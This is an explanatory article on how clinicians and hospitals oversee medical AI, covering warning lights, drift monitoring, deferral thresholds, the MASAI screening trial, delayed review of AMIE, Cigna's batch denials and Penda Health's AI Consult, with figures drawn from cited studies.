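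In its trial registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences planned to set the lights using confidence ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, one of which had also supplied the original advice. A red light meant that the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and an orange light meant that it was higher but short of 100%. Green required 100% confidence from all three models.

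This is the most promising result of any remedy, because the physicians faced wrong advice and did better with the warnings. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on each. But the published average combines flawed and sound cases, so we can't tell whether the warnings also made physicians reject some good advice. We also can't tell which part of the intervention worked. The accuracy figure was meant to remind physicians that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but a similar figure may have reassured participants in the heart-sound experiment.

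The raters may well have had an advantage in this trial that they would lack in a hospital. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the raters had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When a language model makes an error of its own, other models may make it too, because companies train them on much of the same text. If the raters make the same error, the doctor will see a reassuring light beside a wrong answer.

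In this example with invented numbers, an AI makes 50 errors, and a doctor without warnings catches 10 of them. With warnings, the doctor catches 60% of the errors marked red but only 10% of the others, because the lack of a red warning is reassuring. The table shows what happens as the raters make more of the same errors as the AI and so fail to mark them.

| Errors the raters share | Caught among marked errors | Caught among unmarked errors | Total caught |
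|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 of 50 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 40 of 50 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 50 of 50 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the raters share more than 40 of the 50 errors, this doctor would catch more of them without warnings. Real models probably share fewer errors than that. In the NOHARM study, teams of models from different companies did better than one model reviewing its own work, which suggests that their errors differ to some extent. A trial that used the AI's natural errors would show how much protection remains.

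False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a red light appears beside 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. When half of the answers are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark wrong answers. When only 5% are wrong, only 30% do, and doctors may learn to ignore the light. Even then, a doctor who checked only the red answers would examine fewer than one answer in seven and still see 80% of the errors.

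### What a hospital can see

A hospital can detect some AI failures that no single doctor would notice. Suppose an AI normally flags 10% of scans, but flags 15% after the hospital replaces a scanner. A radiologist who reads 40 scans a day would see about six flags instead of four, which is well within normal daily variation. A hospital that processes 2,000 scans a week would see about 300 flags instead of 200, a change far too large to be chance. Pooled data can also reveal that an AI fails in a particular group of patients, even if no single doctor sees many of them.

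Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals, developers and the doctors who treat patients under time pressure should share responsibility for finding malfunctions. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists several reasons why an AI's performance can drift, including changes in the patient population, the imaging equipment and the diagnostic criteria.

The drift may be modest. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) describes a COVID-19 model that a hospital followed for 19 weeks. The model's area under the curve, the chance that it gives a sick patient a higher score than a healthy one, averaged about 0.70 but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. A doctor who saw a few of its scores each day could hardly notice such a difference.

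A change in the number of flags doesn't prove the AI has got worse, since more patients may be ill. The hospital also needs correct answers to compare with the AI's. The paper on chest X-rays proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the images that the AI has called normal. Small samples won't be enough if errors are rare. If the share of missed disease doubled from 1% to 2%, a sample of 300 would contain six misses on average instead of three. But even if nothing had changed, a sample that size would contain six or more about 8% of the time.

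Many hospitals do little of this. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, in 2024 58.1% of US hospitals that used machine learning in their records systems evaluated and monitored it after introduction. The share that checked accuracy for all or most of their models was 70.7%, and 56.9% checked for bias. These figures were higher than in 2023. But *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes much of the monitoring as manual and reactive. Hospitals often rely on informal complaints, occasional audits and reports of harm, which can miss a problem until it has affected patients.

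Published experience is even scarcer. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found that a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. The one guideline it found had little detail on which measures or statistical methods to use. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own algorithms into use in radiology since 2019. They note that few other hospitals have documented practical experience.

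National data can reveal faults that a single hospital might see only once. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports on a study of 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, most commonly because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so a new device deserves the closest monitoring just after a hospital installs it.

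### Evidence from real care

Of these remedies, only monitoring has evidence from real care. That evidence shows that hospitals can track an AI's performance, but it does not show that doing so reduces harm to patients. The experiments on the order of opinions, cognitive forcing, explanations and warnings all used written cases, recordings or simulated patients.

Trials of AI in working clinics exist but are rare. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) cites a trial of generative AI in primary care that randomised groups rather than individual patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found that only 34 of the 1,357 devices the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025 had links to registered prospective trials. Only three devices had studies that measured outcomes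 such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

To test a way of helping doctors judge when to trust an AI, a study needs the AI in both groups, because comparing clinics with and without it would show only whether the AI helps. A health system could randomly assign some clinics to show the AI's answer before the doctor's own assessment and others to show it afterwards. Independent specialists could then review the cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed, and a random sample of those where they agreed, since both may have been wrong.

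## Which cases should reach a specialist, and how many can one review?

A specialist who spends three minutes on each case can check 160 in an eight-hour day without breaks. If an AI system produces 4,000 outputs a day, a hospital needs 25 specialists to check them all at that pace. A single specialist would have 7.2 seconds for each. A hospital that can't provide 25 specialists or accept 7.2-second reviews has to choose which outputs a specialist sees.

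AI assistance doesn't necessarily speed up reading. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which radiologists took about two and a half minutes per mammogram both with and without AI. The AI made them slightly more accurate but didn't increase the number they could read. Radiologists in screening programmes may work faster. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues assumed a rate of 50 mammograms an hour, or 72 seconds each, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

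When AI passes only some cases to a specialist, the time saved is usually a smaller share than the cases removed, because the AI usually handles the easy ones. Suppose that four fifths of cases take two minutes and the rest take seven, for an average of three. If the AI settles all the easy cases, the specialist sees 80% fewer cases but saves only 53% of the time, and can review fewer than 70 cases a day instead of 160. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues, 2026) lists an index of scan complexity among emerging directions for the field. Such an index could help hospitals plan for this harder caseload.

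### Setting the threshold

Under deferral, the AI usually chooses which cases to pass to a person by estimating the probability of disease and comparing it with a threshold. The right threshold depends on the harm of a missed diagnosis, the harm of a false alarm and the cost of an expert's time.

In this example with invented numbers, one expert review of a mammogram costs one unit, a needless recall for further tests costs 10 and a missed cancer costs 500. The expert detects 90% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy women. If the AI puts the probability of cancer at p, the expected cost of each option is:

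- the AI clears the woman: 500p
- the AI recalls her: 10(1 − p)
- an expert decides: 1 + 50p + 0.5(1 − p)

In the last line, 50p is the expected loss from cancers the expert would miss, and 0.5(1 − p) is the expected loss from the expert's false alarms.

| Probability of cancer | AI clears | AI recalls | Expert decides | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.5 | AI clears |
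| 1% | 5.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 | Expert decides |
| 5% | 25.0 | 9.5 | 4.0 | Expert decides |
| 20% | 100.0 | 8.0 | 11.4 | AI recalls |

The expert should review the cases between about 0.33% and 14.3%. Above that range, the expert's time is better used on other cases, because an expert who dismisses one cancer in ten does more harm than the extra recalls would.

If experts are scarce, each review does more harm, because it takes an expert away from another patient. If each review counts as three units of harm, the range shrinks to between 0.78% and 10.9%. The AI then clears women whose risk is up to 0.78%, so it misses more cancers. A hospital that sets its threshold by the number of specialists on duty is making this trade-off, even if it doesn't calculate the harm.

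The calculation assumes that the AI's probabilities are accurate and that the expert is equally good at every level of risk. If a system gives many women a 0.1% probability of cancer when their true risk is 1%, no expert reviews their cases, and the hospital may not discover the mistake until cancers appear.

### Learning when the doctor is better

A threshold on the AI's confidence doesn't account for how accurate the doctor is. Suppose the AI is 70% sure about one kind of image, and doctors are right about such images 60% of the time. On another kind, the AI is 90% sure, but doctors are right 97% of the time. A rule that defers to the doctor below 80% confidence would wrongly send the first kind to the doctor and wrongly leave the second to the AI.

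*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced learning to defer, which trains a system on past cases that include both the human's decision and the correct answer. Training penalizes the system for its own errors on the cases it keeps and for the human's errors on the cases it defers. The system therefore learns to pass cases to the human where the human does better, and its training can focus on accuracy in the rest. Designers can add a penalty for each deferral to account for the human's time.

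*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes CoDoC, an early Google DeepMind system for deciding when an existing diagnostic AI should defer to a doctor. CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the doctor's decision and the correct answer for each past case to estimate the ranges of scores in which the doctor is more reliable than the AI. On past mammograms from the UK, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers, missed no more cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms by 5 to 15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

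These were simulations using decisions doctors had already made. Those doctors had read an ordinary mix of cases and might perform differently if they saw only the difficult ones. They might become tired, or more alert because disease was more common. A deferral rule also goes out of date when the AI changes or the hospital hires different doctors.

Ramesh and colleagues report a simpler proposal from Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team had found that radiologists gave AI advice too little weight. The AI would read the cases it is confident about and doctors would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. This avoids asking doctors to weigh advice they tend to discount. It also hides the AI's uncertain advice, which had made the radiologists less accurate.

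But the two parts of the proposal partly conflict. AI advice helped radiologists most when they were uncertain and the AI was confident. If the AI decides the cases it is confident about, few such cases remain for the doctor. The hospital would need a middle range of confidence in which the AI advises the doctor but doesn't decide the case.

The proposal also depends on confidence being a good sign of accuracy. This was true in the lung pathology study, but not in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. A hospital would have to check this on its own patients before letting confident answers take effect.

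### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening is the largest completed test of using AI to allocate specialists' time. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening in which the AI system Transpara determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

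Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and the researchers told radiologists to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system could mark suspicious areas, but radiologists had to read the image before switching the marks on.

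The researchers showed the score first because they wanted it to influence the radiologists, although this might seem to invite automation bias. They expected people to raise fewer false alarms if they knew cancer was very unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was fairly common.

The table uses interim figures that Lång and colleagues published for about 40,000 women in the trial's AI group. The last column is calculated from their assumption of 50 readings an hour and leaves out meetings about difficult cases.

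| Risk score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | About 33 minutes |

A second radiologist reading the scans of women with low scores would have spent hundreds of hours looking for very few cancers, which is why the trial could cut so much reading without an obvious loss.

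*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) report the full results. Interval cancers are those that a screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives their number.

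| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers counted readings but did not measure how long each one took. If every reading took the same time, the reduction among the first 80,000 women would equal 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

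Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, because they reveal what screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they did. The result shows that removing the second reader from most mammograms did not make screening much worse on this measure, but not that interval cancers became rarer.

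Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group, although random assignment should have given both about the same number of women with cancer. The difference of 65 is about 2.3 times its standard error, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, at the next screening or afterwards. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise measured sensitivity without helping the women. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring because these are the most likely to be harmless. But Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

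MASAI supports using AI to set how many specialists review a case. It provides much less support for letting AI make the final decision, because at least one radiologist read and decided every case. The trial also cannot separate the effect of assigning readers from the effect of showing them the AI's scores and marks. That would have required a third group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's scores and marks.

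The radiologists often overruled the AI, recalling only 38.9% of the women it had flagged as extra high risk. In the first part of the trial, they recalled 189 of 490 such women and found cancer in 136 of those recalled. Recalling the other 301 automatically could have raised the number of false alarms in the AI group by almost half. Hernström and colleagues cite these overrides as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision. That is a fair reading, but it would be stronger with a count of the women who were not recalled and later developed cancer. A hospital could also reduce false alarms from automatic recall by setting a higher threshold.

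The results may not transfer to less experienced radiologists. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. Software updates can also change which cases get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%, so the update would direct a second radiologist to few additional cancers that screening currently misses.

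Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. In England, CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a £10 million study that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the study in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

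### Review after the patient has left

A physician can also review an AI's consultation after it has ended. Live supervision requires a clinician to be available during each conversation. A general practitioner rates every reply from Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan, within 15 minutes. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested delayed review with a version of AMIE, Google's conversational medical system.

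AMIE questioned the patient by text but had instructions not to give a diagnosis or personal medical advice. A second AI checked each reply for such advice before the patient saw it. AMIE then wrote a structured note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. The patient received no advice unless a physician acted. The physician later read the note and draft alongside the full conversation, edited them, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

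The researchers tried this in 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. Two comparison groups, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. Experienced physicians reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them. The leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of AMIE's cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. The clinicians in both groups had no training in this unusual way of working, so the comparison probably underrates them.

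Reviewing an AMIE consultation took a physician about 40% less time than conducting a full text consultation had in an earlier study. That helps, but physicians still couldn't review consultations nearly as fast as an AI could conduct them. If a consultation took 15 minutes, a physician could conduct 32 in eight hours or review 53. A hospital whose AI interviewed 4,000 patients a day would need 75 physicians to review the results.

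The reviewers approved AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing and judged that the reviewers had improved them in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The same group of reviewers improved 12 of the 60 sets of diagnoses written by the early-career physicians, which fits the earlier calculation that review adds less when the first answer is better.

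These ratings may be too harsh on the reviewers. AMIE's notes were long, and reviewers often shortened them, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis. An independent physician might rate the shorter note lower even if the patient would get the same care. From reading the edits, the researchers concluded that reviewers also consistently caught AMIE's invented or misremembered details. But the reviewers found the work mentally demanding and wanted more ways to contact the patient.

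The reviewer needs the conversation as well as the note. In one case, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then used the supposed absence of that pain to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. A physician who read only the note would see no inconsistency. Reading every conversation in full would catch such errors but use up much of the time saved.

Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger test of conversational AI with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. The test follows a small study with real patients in which a safety supervisor could interrupt the AI.

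### Denials signed in bulk

In 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong investigated the US insurer Cigna for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. A Cigna program called PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which the company would pay for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the program prepared a denial, and a company doctor signed it in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file.

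Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending three minutes on each claim would have taken 15,000 hours.

Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody loses care. Matching codes may well be a reasonable way to handle many small claims, and PxDx was much simpler than a modern AI system. But a patient can still receive an unexpected bill, and the doctor's signature suggests that somebody considered whether the treatment was medically necessary.

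Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They argue that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that signing a batch of denials does not count as one. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law.

### When review is nominal

Review is nominal when a person can formally disagree with the AI but has no realistic chance to do so. The most obvious cause is lack of time. A hospital can detect this before it installs a system by dividing the reviewers' working hours by the number of outputs they must approve. If that leaves a few seconds per output and a proper check takes minutes, most approvals will be meaningless.

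More time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the information needed to reach a different answer. Cigna's doctors could have looked at a list of mismatched codes for an hour without learning why a patient's own physician had ordered the test. An AI summary creates the same problem if the reviewer can't open the record it summarizes.

Employers can also discourage disagreement by penalising it. In 2024, ProPublica reported that Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, said managers had pressed her to review cases faster and threatened to dismiss her. Cigna said it expected its doctors to review each case thoroughly and independently. Software can discourage disagreement more mildly by letting a doctor accept a recommendation with one click but requiring a written justification to reject it. A busy doctor may then accept the recommendation whenever the case seems doubtful.

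Reviewers should usually agree with an accurate system, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that their review is a formality. AMIE's reviewers approved nearly all of its messages but spent time on each case and edited many of the notes. A hospital could test whether review is a formality by adding some outputs that it knows to be wrong to the reviewers' ordinary work, since a doctor who approves everything unread would catch none of them. The hospital would have to block these outputs from reaching patients.

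## Does the arrangement work for people who are not specialists?

Many of the people who make the final decision when using a medical AI system are not specialists. They include newly qualified doctors, health workers who run clinics without a physician, and patients who ask a chatbot about a mole. Good advice often helps them most, because they would be wrong more often without it, but they are also the least able to recognise bad advice. Orson Xu, who led a large experiment on skin diagnosis, says in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that AI is often most likely to mislead the people who could benefit most from it.

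Suppose a novice answers yes-or-no questions by guessing and is right half the time, a specialist is right 88% of the time, and an AI is right 90% of the time. If both people copy the AI, the novice gains 40 percentage points and the specialist gains two. If the AI's accuracy then drops to 40%, the novice who copies it does only 10 points worse than by guessing, while the specialist does 48 points worse than by working alone.

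The specialist has more to lose but a far better chance of noticing the drop. If the specialist's errors are unrelated to the AI's, their answers will differ from the AI's in about 20% of cases before the drop and 58% after it. The novice's guesses will differ from the AI's answers half the time both before and after, so the novice cannot use disagreement to detect the drop.

Specialists usually have the knowledge, authority and time to challenge an AI's answer, but other people may have only one or two of these. A patient at home has time and is free to ignore a chatbot, but cannot judge its answer about a mole. A junior doctor may suspect an error but hesitate to contradict a system that senior colleagues chose. A health worker with a full waiting room may have the knowledge and authority to reject a recommendation but no time to think about it.

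### Junior clinicians and students

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, junior clinicians read medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters and detected only 15.8% of the made-up statements, according to *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026). Thirteen percent of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

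If these clinicians read more carefully when a mistake could kill someone, as might be expected, it didn't help. This suggests that they lacked knowledge rather than diligence. They may also have failed to recognise which cases were dangerous. Ashoo cautions that experienced physicians might do better.

Even such a weak check can improve on the AI alone. A reviewer who corrected 15.8% of the errors of a 90% accurate system would raise its accuracy as long as they changed fewer than 1.8% of its correct answers to wrong ones. But they would still leave about 84 of every 100 errors uncorrected, so a hospital could hardly rely on them to make an unsafe system safe.

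Ashoo, a physician, divides checking an AI's answer into three tasks. The reader has to confirm that the sources exist and contain the cited information, judge whether the AI interpreted them correctly, and decide whether its conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. A junior doctor can look up a citation as well as anyone, but judging the conclusion takes much more knowledge and can take nearly as long as answering the question without AI. Links to sources therefore help inexperienced readers mainly with the first and easiest task.

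Medical students also struggle to tell when an AI has helped them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 second-year students to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups felt more influenced by the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so feeling influenced did not indicate whether a student's accuracy had improved or worsened.

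The weakest students gained the most, but this would partly be expected even without AI, because a student who starts with a poor answer has more room to improve and may do better simply by looking at the case again. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found less favourable results in a randomised trial with 111 novice students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over no explanation.

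### Laypeople and physicians judging skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest comparison of people with and without medical training. In the study, 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole, both with and without an AI's answer. Their average accuracy was 69.7% without the AI and 75.8% with it, still below that of the AI alone, which was right on ten of the 12 (83.3%).

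The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI's advice. The written explanations came from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images. The table shows how much each version changed laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What laypeople saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
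| Answer with a heat map of the photograph | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Answer with similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Answer with a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, they had this effect even if dermatologists had rated them as poor. When the AI was wrong, the explanation often described real but ambiguous features of a mole, such as a slightly uneven shape, as if they were signs of cancer. Laypeople could see the uneven shape but had no way of knowing that it was only weak evidence of cancer.

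The 21-point loss is less alarming than it seems because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a better or worse system, written explanations would improve their overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 61% of the time. The explanations would lead to better accuracy than the bare answer whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But the overall differences between the four versions were not statistically significant, so the ranking in the last column is uncertain.

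More seriously, most of the benefit was on harmless moles. Laypeople's accuracy on these rose by about 11 points, which implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas. An app with this effect would spare people some worry and unnecessary appointments but find few additional cancers.

Physicians seemed much harder to mislead. In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes their expertise as a "firewall". But the physicians had a much harder task than the laypeople, with dozens of possible skin conditions instead of two, and their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

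The physicians also left much of the AI's good advice unused. The AI was right in roughly 80% of the cases, but with its help the physicians' first choice was right only about 33% of the time, and one of their three choices was right about 60% of the time. Some of their resistance to wrong advice may therefore have been a general reluctance to follow the AI rather than skill at spotting its errors.

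A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians, gives better evidence that experience helps. Xu's team counted participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among the students. This difference is real but modest, and it fits the findings on mammography, where experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners but still often followed them.

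Written explanations also helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. For laypeople, the explanations weakened this correlation when the AI was wrong. Laypeople may not know enough about a disease to check an explanation, as a physician can.

The experiment gives weaker evidence that the least skilled people defer most. Deferential laypeople had been right 65.8% of the time without AI, compared with 72.5% for the others. But each person saw only two photographs with wrong advice, and anyone who got both wrong counted as deferential. Someone who was bad at judging moles could easily get both wrong while ignoring the AI, so part of the link between low skill and deference comes from how deference was defined.

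### An AI that checks the health worker

In much of the world, patients see a non-specialist whether or not AI is available. Most primary care in Kenya comes from clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult checks their notes for mistakes during each visit. A green mark means it has found no problem, and a yellow one means it has advice that the officer can choose to read. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

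This reverses the usual direction of review. The officer makes a decision and the AI checks it. In both studies at Penda, the AI ran on GPT-4o. The officer still makes the final decision, but patients don't depend on the officer to catch every error the AI makes. If the AI overlooks something, the patient gets the care the officer would have given anyway, unless the green mark has made the officer less careful.

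In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave half of its officers access to the tool. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff took part. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI. The table gives the share of visits with a clinically meaningful error, calculated from the published reductions.

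| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

These are large improvements, but the physicians still found errors in half of the treatment plans that officers made with AI. The ratings are also rather noisy, because two physicians who read the same notes often disagreed about whether they contained an error. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

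At first, officers with AI Consult took little notice of its most serious warnings, the red alerts. About 35 to 40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, a similar rate to that in the comparison group, where the software recorded the alerts but didn't show them to officers. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, had respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was about 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% afterwards.

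Penda's coaching worked, but it could also make it harder for officers to refuse the AI's advice, because anyone who correctly left a red alert unresolved would look worse in the comparison with their peers. One officer complained that the AI kept giving red alerts for injections, even after it was explained in the notes that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, but the independent physicians saw no meaningful diagnostic error in 54% of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis.

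Green marks were not fully reliable either. The physicians found errors in about 21% of the diagnoses and 34% of the treatment plans that the AI had marked green.

### From better notes to healthier patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial at Penda that found no clear benefit to patients. In the trial, 103 clinical officers worked with or without AI Consult, and the main analysis covered 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included deaths and symptoms that did not resolve. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

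Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) nevertheless reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures. This figure is the reduction in the odds of failure with AI after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, which matter because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the 16 clinics. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the trial is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the US broadcaster NPR, which produced the story, that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

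The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. Korom's team had found that officers with AI Consult gradually triggered fewer red alerts on their first attempt, which suggests they were learning from it. The trial began in the same network four days after that study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool or from colleagues who used it.

Officers in the trial failed to act fully on good advice much more often than the AI gave bad advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these choices unjustified. Penda added no incentives to follow the advice during the trial, so a clinic that simply installed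 the software would probably see similar figures.

Bad advice remains a concern even when it is rare. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) found that, in African primary care, the system led officers to remove all the risk in their initial notes in only 8.0% of encounters. The study also warns of an imbalance between officers' adoption of harmful and beneficial outputs.

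The trial's expert panel rated officers' notes, including their diagnoses and treatment plans, more highly when the officers had AI. But the trial found no improvement in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or managed high blood pressure. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nigeria, suggests one reason why better notes may not mean better care. Health workers at two outpatient clinics wrote a plan for each patient and could revise it after receiving LLM feedback, while a physician at the clinic independently made a plan for the same patient.

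The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, and academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans. But Abaluck and colleagues found that the physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. With the LLM's help, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary tract infections, and they did not detect significantly more disease.

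A physician who reads only the notes may give better ratings to complete, well-argued ones, which a language model helps people write. At Penda, the median note was about a fifth longer with AI by the end of the first study, so the reductions in error there may overstate how much the care itself improved. The Nigerian result comes from only two clinics with a different tool, so it doesn't show that the reductions at Penda were illusory.

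### Consultants, judges and call screeners

Professionals outside medicine also find it hard to tell which tasks an AI will get wrong. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, GPT-4 raised the quality of work by 43% for consultants who had scored below average without it and by 17% for those who had scored above average. On a task the researchers had designed to mislead the model, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it, even though they were well educated and free to reject its advice.

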